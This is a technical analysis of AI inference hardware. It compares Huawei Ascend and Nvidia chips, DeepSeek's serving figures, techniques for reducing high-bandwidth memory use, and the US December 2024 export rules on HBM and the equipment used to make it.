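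The test used 256 of the accelerators to serve DeepSeek-R1 with 8-bit weights. Six groups of 16 handled prefill, and the other 160 worked as a single decode group. Since each accelerator has two dies, the decode group had 320 of them, and each die held one expert per layer. (The extra places went to copies of busy experts and of the expert that every token uses.)

In prefill, each accelerator processed 5,655 tokens per second with 4,096-token prompts. The paper's abstract gives 6,688, a projection that assumes the work spreads perfectly evenly over the experts. The figure for SGLang on Nvidia's H100, which doesn't rely on that assumption, is 6,288.

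The decode results depend heavily on how quickly users want their tokens:

| Target time per token | Prompt + answer, tokens | Requests per accelerator | Time per token | Tokens per second per accelerator | Full decode step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 ms | 1,024 + 1,024 | 128 | 46.8 ms | 2,733 | 80 ms |
| 50 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 96 | 49.4 ms | 1,943 | 84 ms |
| 30 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 24 | 24.6 ms | 974 | 42 ms |
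| 15 ms | 4,096 + 256 | 8 | 14.9 ms | 538 | 25 ms |

Tightening the target from 50 to 15 milliseconds cuts output by 72%, so an operator would need 3.6 times as many chips to produce the same number of tokens. The last column is the time per token multiplied by 1.7, the assumed average number of tokens from each step of speculative decoding. Output would be lower if users' text were harder to predict.

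DeepSeek-R1's dimensions imply that in each 84-millisecond step, every accelerator reads roughly 33 GB of weights and at most 28 GB of caches for 96 requests. At the 910C's 3.2 TB/s, this takes 19 milliseconds. The system splits each batch in two so that one half can calculate while the other communicates. If it reads the weights again for each half, the reading time rises to 29 milliseconds. The arithmetic would take just under 30 milliseconds at peak speed. Even if reading and arithmetic never overlapped, about a third of the step would be left for communication, waiting and inefficient code.

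With 8 requests, reading from memory takes about 11 of the step's 25 milliseconds. Memory bandwidth therefore matters more when users want fast output, as predicted, but reading doesn't take up most of the step in either case.

Zuo and colleagues report that the attention operation, run on a single die under conditions chosen to strain the memory, used 84.1% of peak memory bandwidth. This is close to the 89.6% that DeepSeek's code reaches on an H800. In large matrix multiplications, the die reached about 80% of its peak arithmetic speed and used at most a fifth of its bandwidth. By the estimate above, average use over the whole 84-millisecond step was between a quarter and a third of peak bandwidth.

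Memory capacity doesn't seem to have been the limit either. The 33 GB of weights and 28 GB of caches fill only about half of a 128 GB accelerator. Zuo and colleagues say output is higher with shorter conversations because smaller caches leave room for larger batches, but the 50-millisecond target probably stopped the batch from growing before the memory was full.

The prefill and decode stages were also measured separately, so the results don't describe one balanced service. With 4,096-token prompts and 256-token answers, the decode chips could finish about 1,200 requests per second, while the prefill chips could start only about 130. An operator serving requests of these lengths would need to move most of the decode chips to prefill, where HBM bandwidth matters much less.

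The CloudMatrix reduces prefill work by storing old caches in a pool of the ordinary DRAM attached to its processors. When 90% of the input had been seen before, prefill throughput was 2.28 times as high as without the pool.

### DeepSeek's production service

Benchmarks use tidy requests of equal length. DeepSeek's disclosure about its own service covers real traffic: all requests to its V3 and R1 models over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February 2025. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* and Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6* (2025) reproduce the figures:

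| Measure | DeepSeek's figure |
|---|---|
| Input tokens | 608 billion |
| Input tokens found in stored caches | 342 billion (56.3%) |
| Output tokens | 168 billion |
| Average context per output token | 4,989 tokens |
| Average output speed | 20 to 22 tokens per second |
| Prefill throughput per eight-chip H800 server | 73,700 tokens per second, including cache hits |
| Decode throughput per eight-chip H800 server | 14,800 tokens per second |

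DeepSeek kept reusable caches on disk, so more than half of the input needed no fresh prefill, and its caches took up no HBM between requests. Excluding cache hits, prefill ran at about 4,000 tokens per second per chip. Decode ran at 1,850 tokens per second per chip, slightly slower than on the CloudMatrix at similar context lengths.

At 20 to 22 tokens per second, each user waited 45 to 50 milliseconds per token. An H800 has the same memory speed as an H100 and can read its entire 80 GB in 24 milliseconds, so here too raw bandwidth accounts for only part of the time. These figures are averages, though, and chips may have come closer to their memory limit at busy times of day. The service also predates today's coding agents, whose contexts can be many times longer than 5,000 tokens.

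Ant Group ran the same R1 model on H20s in 2025. LMSYS reports 5,700 output tokens per second per eight-chip server with 4,096-token inputs, compared with DeepSeek's 14,800 on H800s. The 96 GB H20 used in the test has about a fifth more memory bandwidth than an H800 but less than a sixth of its arithmetic speed. The H800 servers were 2.6 times as fast. They would have been nearly seven times as fast if only arithmetic speed mattered, and slower than the H20 servers if only bandwidth mattered. The two companies used different software and loads, so the exact ratio means little, but the result suggests that slow arithmetic limits a busy server with short contexts. Huawei's 950DT has about three times the arithmetic speed of an H20, so this should limit it less.

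### Software and communication between chips

Software can change the output of identical hardware by a larger factor than any of these differences between chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test of a GB300 rack, which holds 72 of Nvidia's recent chips. At about 35 tokens per second per user, the rack produced 1,920 tokens per second per chip with serving software based on vLLM and 9,228 with software based on SGLang. The memory was the same, so the vLLM setup must have been running far below the limit that the memory sets.

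Other tests of DeepSeek V4 support the same conclusion. The PyTorch project, which develops a widely used AI framework, reports that software updates between V4's release and June 2026 raised throughput on GB300s by a factor of 2.1 for users receiving 40 tokens per second. Shan and colleagues recorded a more than hundredfold gain on AMD's MI355X in about a month, although the first version was barely usable, at 1 or 2 tokens per second per user. The MI355X has 1.5 times as much HBM as Nvidia's B200, yet SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* found that it fell behind at high throughput and attributed this to AMD's code.

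Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so similar gains may be possible on Ascend chips. Doubling throughput with better code would add as much capacity as doubling the number of chips, without requiring more HBM. The amount of HBM in China therefore doesn't alone determine how many tokens China can generate.

HBM supply could still limit the number of chips, even if poor software leaves most of each 950DT's bandwidth unused. Adding a second 950DT would nearly double output, but Huawei can't build one without more HBM. Slow software is therefore a good argument against treating bandwidth as the limit on each chip's speed today, but a much weaker one against HBM limiting Chinese inference as a whole.

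Communication between chips also takes time, particularly in mixture-of-experts models. At each mixture-of-experts layer, the server has to send every token to the chips that hold its experts and then collect the results. DeepSeek calculates that overlapping this traffic with computation could make V4-Flash's expert layers up to 1.92 times as fast as simple code without overlap. Shan and colleagues note that this means the simple code must spend nearly half its time communicating.

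Huawei's network seems to give the CloudMatrix an advantage. With the experts spread across 256 dies, Zuo and colleagues measured 0.15 milliseconds to send out the tokens and another 0.15 to collect the results. DeepSeek's code on 256 H800s took 0.19 and 0.36 milliseconds. Over R1's 58 expert layers, this adds about 17 milliseconds per step on the CloudMatrix and 32 on the H800s, before any overlap with computation. Running the batch in two halves to hide this delay raised decode throughput by only 6 to 9% on the CloudMatrix, compared with a reported 35% on H100s, because there was less delay to hide.

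A good network can also relieve a shortage of memory capacity. When Ant Group spread V4-Pro over 32 H20s instead of 16, each chip held fewer experts and had room for twice as many requests at 256K tokens and above. But more traffic had to leave the server. With 16 or 32 short requests per chip, the 16-chip setup was generally faster, by up to 20% per chip in the comparison that LMSYS highlights.

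## Experiments and chip designs that need less high-bandwidth memory

Ant Group nearly tripled the output of its H20s on 64,000-token inputs without changing the hardware, mainly by shrinking the weights and caches so that more requests fit in memory. If Chinese engineers can keep finding savings like this, a shortage of HBM will matter much less. That possibility is probably the strongest objection to the idea that HBM limits Chinese inference.

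Some methods reduce how much a server has to store, some reduce how much it has to read at each step, and some do both:

| Method | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models designed with smaller caches | Saves | Saves | Developers must train the model that way |
| Reading only selected tokens | No saving | Saves | Model may overlook a relevant token |
| Storing caches at fewer bits | Saves | Saves | Errors, which grow quickly below 4 bits |
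| Discarding old tokens | Saves | Saves | Lost details cannot be recovered |
| Moving caches to DRAM or flash | Saves | Little or no saving | Slower access |
| Predicting several tokens per step | Uses slightly more | Saves | Extra arithmetic |
| Separate prefill chips | Prefill chips can do without HBM | Prefill chips can do without HBM | Two kinds of chip to balance |

### Smaller caches in DeepSeek's models

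DeepSeek-V3 compresses its cache with a method called multi-head latent attention. During training, the model learns to store one vector per token at each layer instead of every head's keys and values. The vector has 576 numbers and V3 has 61 layers, so at two bytes per number each token takes about 70 KB. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) compares this with 328 KB for Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B and 516 KB for Meta's LLaMA-3.1 405B.

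V4 goes further by merging tokens. Most of its layers alternate between two designs (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026). The first, compressed sparse attention, merges every 4 tokens into one entry. A small component called an indexer then scores all the entries against the current token, and the model reads only the 1,024 highest-scoring entries (512 in V4-Flash). The second merges every 128 tokens into one entry and reads all the entries. Both also keep the latest 128 tokens unmerged, because nearby words usually matter most.

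DeepSeek estimates that at a context of one million tokens, V4's cache is about 2% of the size of a conventional one with 8 key-value heads and 16-bit numbers. A conventional cache for V4-Pro's 61 layers would take 250 KB per token, so V4-Pro needs about 5 KB per token.

In September 2026, DeepSeek cut the cache again, to 890 bytes per token. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a model in which most layers reuse the cache of an earlier layer, so only 4 of the 40 layers store one for the full context. Each entry takes 356 bytes, made up of 512 numbers at 4 bits each, a short key for the indexer, and scaling factors. Three of the four layers store one entry for every two tokens and the fourth stores one for every token, for a total of 2.5 entries, or 890 bytes, per token.

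| Model | Cache per token | Cache for a 128k-token request |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 405B | 516 KB | 68 GB |
| DeepSeek-V1 | 389 KB | 51 GB |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 328 KB | 43 GB |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 70 KB | 9.2 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | about 5 KB | 0.7 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | about 3.5 KB | 0.5 GB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.89 KB | 0.12 GB |

All of these reductions save both capacity and bandwidth. The indexer saves additional bandwidth but no capacity. By a rough count from the published dimensions, V4-Pro reads about 0.7 GB of its 5 GB cache at each step with a million tokens of context. The server still has to store the other 4.3 GB because the indexer might pick any of it for the next token.

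The loss in quality from a smaller cache is hard to determine. DeepSeek reports that V4-Flash's base model beats V3.2's on most benchmarks, but it also changed the training data and other parts of the design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cache's effect. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports only a marginal loss from storing the cache at 4 bits. It kept the latest 128 tokens at 8 bits because the model was more sensitive to errors there.

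V4.1-Flash also has about twice as many weights as V4-Flash (552 billion against 284 billion). Even at 4 bits each, the extra weights take up 134 GB. The smaller cache offsets this only once a server holds about 50 million tokens of context, equivalent to 1,500 simultaneous users with 32k tokens each. But compared with V4-Pro, both the weights and the caches are smaller. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports that its base model has similar knowledge, reasoning and coding ability to V4-Pro's, with a third of the weights.

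This estimate of the HBM bandwidth such a model would need uses the servers from the LLaMA-3 70B example, with eight 950DTs or eight 950PRs at their announced speeds. It assumes that 128k-token requests to V4.1-Flash fill the servers and that the weights take up 300 GB. Each request needs about 0.12 GB of cache, of which the server reads about 35 MB per step, and each token takes about 40 billion calculations.

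| Server | Requests that fit | Time to read memory | Time for arithmetic | Tokens per second, all users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight 950DTs | 7,100 | 17 ms | 36 ms | 200,000 |
| Eight 950PRs | 6,000 | 40 ms | 30 ms | 150,000 |

With LLaMA-3 70B, the 950DTs produced 2.5 times as many tokens as the 950PRs. Here they produce only a third more, and they are limited by arithmetic instead of memory, even with long contexts. This is strong evidence against the claim that decode always needs HBM.

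But the result depends on thousands of simultaneous users. With 1,000 requests, both servers spend most of their time reading weights, and a step takes 10 milliseconds on the 950DTs and 26 on the 950PRs. These figures are best cases. Huawei's measured steps on the CloudMatrix took about three times as long as the reading alone.

### Compressing caches and discarding tokens

Operators can also shrink an existing model's cache. The simplest way is quantization, which stores each number with fewer bits. A server that stores caches at 4 bits instead of 16 can hold about four times as many and reads a quarter as much data for each. In the LLaMA-3 70B example, eight 950PRs could serve 82 long requests instead of 20 and produce about 1,030 tokens per second instead of 260, which is more than the 950DTs produced with 16-bit caches.

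Singh finds that with simple methods, quality declines at an increasing rate below 4 bits. Keys are harder to compress because a few of their dimensions contain very large numbers, which distort the scale used for the rest. KVQuant, a method that treats these outliers separately, reached 3 bits with almost no loss in the model's ability to predict text.

Very low bit counts also save less than they seem to, because the server has to store scaling factors along with the numbers. In *PackKV*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) calculate that a popular 2-bit method shrinks keys by a factor of 6.4 rather than 8. Their own method starts with ordinary quantization, then rearranges the tokens in the cache so that similar numbers sit together, which is possible because token order doesn't affect the result during decode. It stores each group with only as many bits as it needs. The chip unpacks the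 numbers during the calculation, so only compressed data has to travel from memory.

Jiang and colleagues tested this on six models and six benchmarks. At the same accuracy as the best earlier quantization methods, the method compressed keys about 2.5 times as much and values about 2.8 times as much. Multiplications that use the cache ran 76% faster than Nvidia's standard routine for keys and 172% faster for values. These speedups are for single operations, so a whole server would gain less. One of the two test chips was the RTX Pro 6000, which has no HBM.

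Eviction discards tokens that the model seems unlikely to need. SnapKV, for example, keeps the earlier tokens that the end of the prompt draws on most. According to Singh, it comes close to full accuracy on long-context benchmarks while keeping a quarter of the cache or less. But discarded tokens can't be recovered, so if a user asks about a clause in the middle of a contract and the server has dropped it, the model can't answer correctly. Accuracy on such tasks falls suddenly rather than gradually. In *Accelerating LLM Inference via Dynamic KV Cache Placement in Heterogeneous Memory System*, Fang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tracked tokens in a small LLaMA model and saw their importance rise and fall repeatedly during an answer, which makes it hard to know which ones are safe to drop.

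Weights can also take up less memory. DeepSeek trained V4 to work with 4-bit expert weights, which are half the size of V3's. Huawei's 950 chips can calculate directly with 4-bit numbers, and Tom's Hardware describes the Atlas 350 card as the first Chinese accelerator optimized for them.

Some of these savings overlap. V4.1-Flash already stores its main cache at 4 bits and merges or shares most of the rest, so an operator would probably gain much less from applying *PackKV* to it than to an older model. When contexts are short, the server mostly reads weights, so a smaller cache barely speeds up each step.

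### Moving caches to server memory and flash

A server can keep reusable caches, such as those for a system prompt or the earlier turns of a conversation, in ordinary DRAM or on solid-state drives (SSDs) until a request needs them again. This frees HBM between requests and avoids repeating prefill, and the output is the same as if the server had recomputed the caches. It doesn't reduce the bandwidth needed for decode, because the cache must be back in fast memory before the model can use it.

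Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, built its serving system Mooncake around a shared pool of this kind, and Huawei offers similar software called the Unified Cache Manager. The same approach produced the large savings in prefill at DeepSeek's production service and on the CloudMatrix.

DeepSeek's smaller caches make this much cheaper, but the unmerged recent tokens caused an unexpected problem. Every layer stores its own copy of them, and across a whole text they take up about eight times as much space as the merged entries. *DeepSeek-V4* describes several ways to avoid storing them all. One was to store none and recompute them, which for V4-Pro means running about 7,800 tokens through the model again whenever a user returns. DeepSeek found that this took too much computation in production. V4.1-Flash keeps these tokens in server DRAM for a few minutes and, if they have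 expired, recomputes only the last 128. The recomputed cache is slightly inaccurate, but *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reports almost no effect on the quality of answers. With this change, long-term storage fell to an eighth of what V4-Flash needed, and DeepSeek keeps the merged entries for at least 72 hours.

V4.1-Flash also moves part of the model itself out of HBM. It has 196 billion additional parameters in lookup tables, which hold information about short sequences of tokens. The input text alone determines which rows the model will need, so the server can fetch them from ordinary DRAM in advance. At one byte per parameter, the tables would otherwise take up 196 GB of HBM.

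Using slower memory during decode is harder. Saxena and colleagues measured a gain on Nvidia's Grace Hopper, but it depended on their software for reading from both memories at once. The usual method of copying data into HBM just before use made each token 6% slower at the same batch size, because the copying uses HBM bandwidth. Throughput fell by a factor of five when Nvidia's driver moved the data automatically.

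Fang and colleagues estimated how much faster decoding could be with better placement of tokens in memory. They simulated a similar chip running prompts of about 30,000 tokens, with only 8 GB of HBM left for caches. Moving the most useful tokens into HBM at the right moments made decoding up to 5.87 times as fast as leaving everything where it was first written. However, their algorithm relied on advance knowledge of which tokens the model would need, which a real server doesn't have. A realistic rule, which moved tokens into HBM when the model accessed them, gave little speedup unless the model skipped most of its context.

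Flash memory holds far more data than DRAM in the same space. Wang and colleagues, mostly at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, propose stacking flash like HBM and placing it in the accelerator package, which would add bandwidth as well as capacity. With six flash stacks, their design delivers an average of 2.49 times the throughput per GPU of an HBM-only version, if each token may take up to 100 milliseconds.

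Flash takes about 4 microseconds to begin delivering data, 40 times as long as HBM, so the design has to read from thousands of places at once and fetch data early. Flash also wears out, but the wear seems manageable. Wang and colleagues estimate from DeepSeek's published traffic that each GPU would write 23 to 27 TB of cache per day, while a 1 TB device could take about 55 TB per day for five years. But the flash stacks need the same kind of vertical connections and advanced packaging as HBM, so the design would replace scarce memory with another product that is hard to make.

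### Predicting several tokens per step

DeepSeek's version of speculative decoding, multi-token prediction, uses a small extra module to guess the next tokens. The full model keeps only the guesses before the first mistake, so one read of the weights and caches can yield several tokens. Zhao and colleagues report that this makes V3 much faster without reducing accuracy, because the full model checks every guess.

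The method saves bandwidth by using arithmetic units that would otherwise be idle, so it suits a chip with slow memory. Huawei assumed an average of 1.7 tokens per step in its CloudMatrix test. At that rate, the 950PRs in the LLaMA-3 70B example would produce a token every 46 milliseconds instead of every 78.

It doesn't save capacity, since the extra module and its working data take up some memory. The full model also wastes arithmetic on wrong guesses, and a mixture-of-experts model has to read more experts.

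V4.1-Flash's prediction module proposes five tokens at a time and estimates how likely each one is to be right. The server checks more or fewer of them for each request depending on these estimates and how busy it is. A busy server has less spare computing capacity for checking uncertain guesses, so the method helps least during periods of high demand, when operators need more output.

### Prefill without HBM: the Ascend 950PR

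Prefill gains little from fast memory, so Huawei made separate chips for prefill and decode. The prefill chip may have no HBM.

Xu announced that both chips would use Huawei's own memory. The 950PR would use HiBL 1.0, described as a "proprietary, low-cost HBM" that is more cost-effective than HBM3E and HBM4E. The 950DT would use the faster HiZQ 2.0. Xu presented this as matching each chip's memory to its work, since prefill needs less bandwidth, and less local capacity if some data can sit in other layers of memory. Xu didn't mention a shortage of HBM.

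Epoch AI believes that the shortage explains the design. Besides the purported photograph, it has several grounds for thinking that HiBL 1.0 is closer to LPDDR:

- The 950PR has the same capacity as the older 910C but only half the bandwidth.

- The 950PR was in mass production in early 2026, when CXMT was making too little HBM for hundreds of thousands of chips but a substantial amount of LPDDR.
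- Huawei scheduled the 950DT for the end of the year, by which time CXMT would be making more HBM.

The chip's specifications also fit this explanation. Its memory supplies 12.5 GB/s for each gigabyte it holds, while the lowest figure for HBM in Ma and Patterson's comparison is 19, for HBM2E stacks at their largest capacity. But the chip's 1.6 TB/s would be very fast for LPDDR. Fang and colleagues put the LPDDR5X attached to Nvidia's Grace processor at 500 GB/s, so Huawei would need a connection about three times as fast.

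All of this evidence is indirect, and the photograph may not be genuine. Epoch AI also considers it possible that CXMT designed a custom memory for Huawei, somewhere between ordinary DRAM and HBM. TrendForce, relaying the Chinese site Mydrivers, calls HiZQ 2.0 a proprietary HBM technology and HiBL 1.0 only a "memory system", but that could just be loose wording. A teardown would show whether HiBL 1.0 is stacked DRAM. If it is, the 950PR would compete with the 950DT for the same scarce manufacturing steps. That would matter because Epoch AI estimates that the 950PR will make up half of the chips Huawei produces in 2026.

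How much HBM this saves depends on how much of the work is prefill. Prefill took up about two-fifths of the chips in DeepSeek's service, but it would take up about 85% for the 4,096-token prompts and 256-token answers in Huawei's CloudMatrix test if no stored caches were used. Agents often work this way, reading long files and writing short commands.

However, some of the other methods reduce the need for prefill chips rather than decode chips. Reusing stored caches avoids prefill, and V4.1-Flash nearly halves the arithmetic for prefill by running most of the prompt through only half of its layers. Both make inference cheaper, but decode then makes up a larger share of the remaining work, and Huawei wants HBM for decode.

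### Longer contexts and Nvidia's customers

But American companies can use the same methods. DeepSeek publishes its designs, and Epoch AI notes that advances that reduce the need for memory bandwidth would ease Nvidia's constraints as well as Huawei's. In the LLaMA-3 70B example, 4-bit caches raise the output of the 950DTs from 650 to about 2,600 tokens per second, which is still 2.5 times the output of the 950PRs. The same change would raise an Nvidia server's output roughly fourfold too.

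Huawei could even fall further behind Nvidia if smaller caches make arithmetic speed the limit, as in the V4.1-Flash example. Nvidia's B300 has twice the memory bandwidth of Huawei's 950DT but 6.75 times its 4-bit arithmetic speed.

This reply works for a comparison between China and the United States, but it doesn't show that HBM limits how much inference China can run. If a Chinese server produces four times as many tokens from the same HBM, China can serve more users whatever happens elsewhere. The savings may also help China more in one respect, because they make chips with LPDDR more useful for decode, and Chinese companies can get LPDDR much more easily than HBM. Nvidia's customers have less to gain from that, because Nvidia has the largest HBM supply in the world.

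The other reply is that growing demand will use up the savings. *FengHuang* expects AI agents to increase context lengths and the memory needed for caches, even with latent attention. DeepSeek's experience supports this. V4's cache was already at most a tenth the size of V3.2's, yet *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* describes large caches as a strain on HBM and SSDs, and attributes this to the spread of agents that work on long tasks.

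So far, memory savings per conversation have well outpaced the growth in context length. The average context in DeepSeek's service in early 2025 was about 5,000 tokens, which takes up 350 MB in V3's 16-bit format. V4-Pro can fit about 70,000 tokens in the same space, and V4.1-Flash almost 400,000. The fourfold growth in context length over two years that Wang and colleagues cite would use up only a small part of this saving. But a coding agent can fill V4-Pro's 70,000 tokens in one session, and one person can run many agents at once. Total demand for HBM could therefore keep rising even if the average conversation needs much less of it.

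## What the US rules of December 2024 control and leave out

Chinese companies can get LPDDR more easily than HBM partly because the main US restriction on memory covers only HBM, the faster of the two. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued that restriction on 2 December 2024 in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). The rule limits sales to China of both HBM and the machines that Chinese factories would need to make it.

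The rule took effect the day it was issued, but sellers had until 31 December to comply with the parts on HBM and machines. Shipments already on their way on 6 January 2025 had until 3 February to arrive, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions/Additions to* (2024), a set of slides for exporters. Chinese companies bought large amounts of HBM before the deadline.

The bureau argued that AI processors cannot reach their full speed without fast memory and that China's own AI chips depend on imported HBM, so cutting off the imports would slow China's efforts to make AI chips at home. It called HBM critical for inference as well as training. It said it wanted to slow China because AI could be used for military and intelligence purposes, help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. These statements show what the US government expected the rule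 to do, but not whether it worked.

### Which memory counts as HBM

The rule adds HBM to the US list of controlled goods as entry 3A090.c. The entry covers DRAM with a memory bandwidth density above 2 GB/s per square millimetre, where

memory bandwidth density = bandwidth / area of the stack or package

The controls apply to custom memory designs as well as those that follow the HBM standard published by JEDEC, the industry's standards body. If a seller puts a stack inside a larger package, the rules use the area of the package rather than that of the stack.

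The bureau chose to limit bandwidth density because a limit on total bandwidth per stack would have let chip designers replace each restricted stack with several smaller, slower ones. A stack with half the area and half the bandwidth has the same density, so it remains controlled.

An HBM2 stack covers about 92 square millimetres, and HBM2E and HBM3 stacks cover about 110. A common LPDDR5 package measures 12.4 by 14 millimetres. With these approximate sizes, the formula gives:

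| Memory | Bandwidth | Approximate area | Density (GB/s per mm²) | Area at which density would fall to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HBM2, early version | 256 GB/s | 92 mm² | 2.8 | 128 mm² |
| HBM2, faster version | 307 GB/s | 92 mm² | 3.3 | 154 mm² |
| HBM2E | 460 GB/s | 110 mm² | 4.2 | 230 mm² |
| HBM3 | 819 GB/s | 110 mm² | 7.4 | 410 mm² |
| LPDDR5 | 51 GB/s | 174 mm² | 0.3 | 26 mm² |

The last column shows that small errors in the sizes would not change which memory the rule covers. An HBM2E stack would have to be more than twice as large to fall outside the rule, and an LPDDR5 package would have to shrink to about 5 millimetres on each side to be covered. The HBM2E result agrees with the bureau's statement that every HBM stack then in production exceeded the threshold.

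The formula also applies regardless of how the memory is built, which matters for the disputed memory in Huawei's Ascend 950PR. That memory supplies 1.6 TB/s in total, so it would count as HBM under US law if its packages together cover less than 800 square millimetres, even if its design is closer to LPDDR. A foreign company would then need a US licence to sell the same memory to China.

Ordinary LPDDR falls well outside the entry. Huawei faces a separate restriction because it has been on the US Entity List since 2019. Suppliers need special licences to sell goods that fall under US export law to organisations on this list, which the US government considers a security or foreign policy risk.

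### How the rule reaches Samsung and SK Hynix

A country's export laws normally apply to goods leaving that country. Under its foreign direct product rules, the United States also claims authority over certain foreign-made goods if the goods, or the main equipment in the factory that made them, are the direct product of listed US technology or software.

Suppose Samsung makes an HBM2E stack in South Korea and wants to sell it to a chip designer in Shanghai. The stack's density puts it under 3A090.c. Samsung's factory almost certainly uses some machine based on US technology. The bureau found such machines so common that, in a related rule on equipment, it presumes every chip depends on at least one. The stack therefore falls under the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, as the US law firm Covington explains, and Samsung needs the US government's permission to sell it.

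The bureau reviews such an application with a presumption of denial. It presumes approval only if the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent company are both outside China, Macau and all other countries under a US arms embargo. A Korean company's plant in China could qualify. A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by taking delivery abroad, because a seller needs a licence wherever the stacks go if it knows they are for a company headquartered in China.

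The rule's exemptions for some allied countries cover machines, not HBM. The legal controls on loose HBM stacks are therefore strong. All three large suppliers need a licence to sell any HBM that a Chinese AI chip designer would want, and the bureau will normally refuse it.

### Slower stacks and finished chips

The rule leaves a narrow opening for the slowest HBM. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exception High Bandwidth Memory (HBM)* lets sellers export stacks without an individual licence if the density is below 3.3 GB/s per square millimetre. The other conditions are strict:

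- The seller must have its headquarters in the United States or one of a group of allied countries, and no ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country.
- The company that designed the finished chip must buy the stacks directly, and US law must not otherwise bar it from receiving them.
- The stacks must go straight to the packaging site. Distributors can't use the exception, and neither can a packaging site in China at a factory that makes advanced chips.
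- A packaging company from the United States or an allied country must confirm in writing that it packaged the stacks and sent them to the designer. Any other packaging company must return the finished chips to the seller, who counts the stacks inside before passing them on.
- The finished chip must stay below the limits at which the United States restricts AI processors.

If more than 1% of the stacks are missing after packaging, the seller must resolve the discrepancy before shipping anything more to the companies involved, or report it to the bureau within 60 days.

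Early HBM2 is well below the density limit of 3.3. The faster version is so close to the limit that a small difference in stack size would determine whether it qualifies, and HBM2E is well above it. A Chinese designer could perhaps use the exception for a modest networking or graphics chip, but not for a serious AI accelerator, because the last condition rules out any chip that the United States would refuse to sell to China.

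Entry 3A090.c does not control HBM already packaged with a processor if processing is the "dominant function" of the package. The bureau reasoned that other parts of 3A090 already restrict AI processors, so controlling the memory inside them as well would add nothing. The entry does cover HBM fixed to a logic chip that serves only as its control interface.

The limits on processors depend on arithmetic speed and on that speed relative to the chip's area, not on memory. When the rule took effect, a processor with slow arithmetic and a lot of HBM could fall outside both controls. Nvidia's H20 fits this description, and it has at least as much memory bandwidth as Huawei's newest decode chip. For serving long conversations, this is a large gap in the controls. Chinese companies have used it by buying foreign accelerators that contain HBM, and some firms reportedly attached HBM loosely to simple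 processors so that buyers in China could remove it.

### Controls on making HBM in China

The rest of the rule mostly concerns production in China. US law already required licences for supplies to Chinese factories that make "advanced-node" chips, and the bureau changed the definition of advanced DRAM. The old test was a half-pitch (half the distance between repeated features on the chip) of 18 nanometres or less. DRAM now counts as advanced if it meets either of two conditions:

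- Each memory cell takes up less than 0.0019 square micrometres.
- The stack or package holds more than 0.288 gigabits per square millimetre.

The limit on cell area is almost equivalent to the old limit of 18 nanometres on half-pitch. A DRAM cell usually takes up six times the square of the half-pitch, or 0.00194 square micrometres at 18 nanometres. The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it did not intend to change the effect of the existing controls. It wanted to stop factories from getting around them by using more compact cells or stacking dies, and it noted that the old definition did not cover HBM.

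The density limit covers HBM. A 16 GB stack of HBM2E holds 128 gigabits on about 110 square millimetres, or roughly 1.2 gigabits per square millimetre, which is four times the limit. Each of its eight dies has a density of only about 0.15, so if a Chinese factory made HBM from DRAM too old to count as advanced, the finished HBM would still count as advanced.

The drafting is inconsistent, because the limit is in gigabits but a note to the definition measures capacity in gigabytes, which are eight times as large. In gigabytes, the same HBM2E stack has a density of about 0.15, below the 0.288 limit. The bureau clearly meant to include HBM, so gigabits must be the right unit.

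The definition affects CXMT whether or not it is on the Entity List. A US company needs a licence to supply a building in China if it knows that advanced DRAM is produced there. If that building is physically connected to another, the supplier has to treat both as restricted unless it can show that the second makes only older chips. This control does not cover a separate building for older DRAM.

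The rule also adds controls on specific machines, including two used to make the vertical connections inside an HBM stack. A factory makes these connections by etching deep, narrow holes into the silicon and filling them with metal. It then thins the wafer from the back until the metal is almost exposed, and a second machine etches away the silicon still covering the metal.

For the first of these steps, the rule covers machines designed to etch holes at least ten times as deep as they are wide, at more than 7 micrometres per minute and with less than 2% variation. At that speed, a hole 50 micrometres deep takes about seven minutes. For the second, it covers machines that can stop at a precise thickness and correct for uneven grinding. The bureau set these figures to describe machines that are fast and consistent enough for mass production. A laboratory could make working stacks with worse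 equipment, but it would probably make fewer and discard more.

Other additions cover machines that deposit metals and insulating layers in advanced DRAM. The slides list 24 new types of controlled tools in total, many of them for logic chips as well as memory.

Many of the best chipmaking machines come from outside the United States, so the bureau wrote two more foreign direct product rules for equipment. One applies to the most sensitive machines going to China or another embargoed country. The other covers a wider range of machines but only 16 organisations, which the bureau marked with "Footnote 5" on the Entity List. They include affiliates of SMIC, China's leading maker of logic chips, and the small DRAM maker Fujian Jinhua.

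Both rules treat a foreign machine as subject to US law if it contains even one chip made with US technology, which Covington describes as a new approach. Almost every modern machine contains a chip, and the bureau presumes that every chip depends on US technology, so the two rules could in principle cover nearly all the equipment they list.

In practice, the rules leave out the most important foreign suppliers. The bureau exempted 33 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands, because their governments belong to international export control agreements and can impose their own restrictions on the machines. Tokyo Electron can ship a sensitive etching machine from Japan to China without a US licence if Japan allows it. South Korea is not one of the 33, so a Korean toolmaker may need US permission for a sale that its Japanese competitor can make without it. A country can also gain an exemption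 from the rule on the most sensitive machines by adopting equivalent controls.

### Changes up to December 2026

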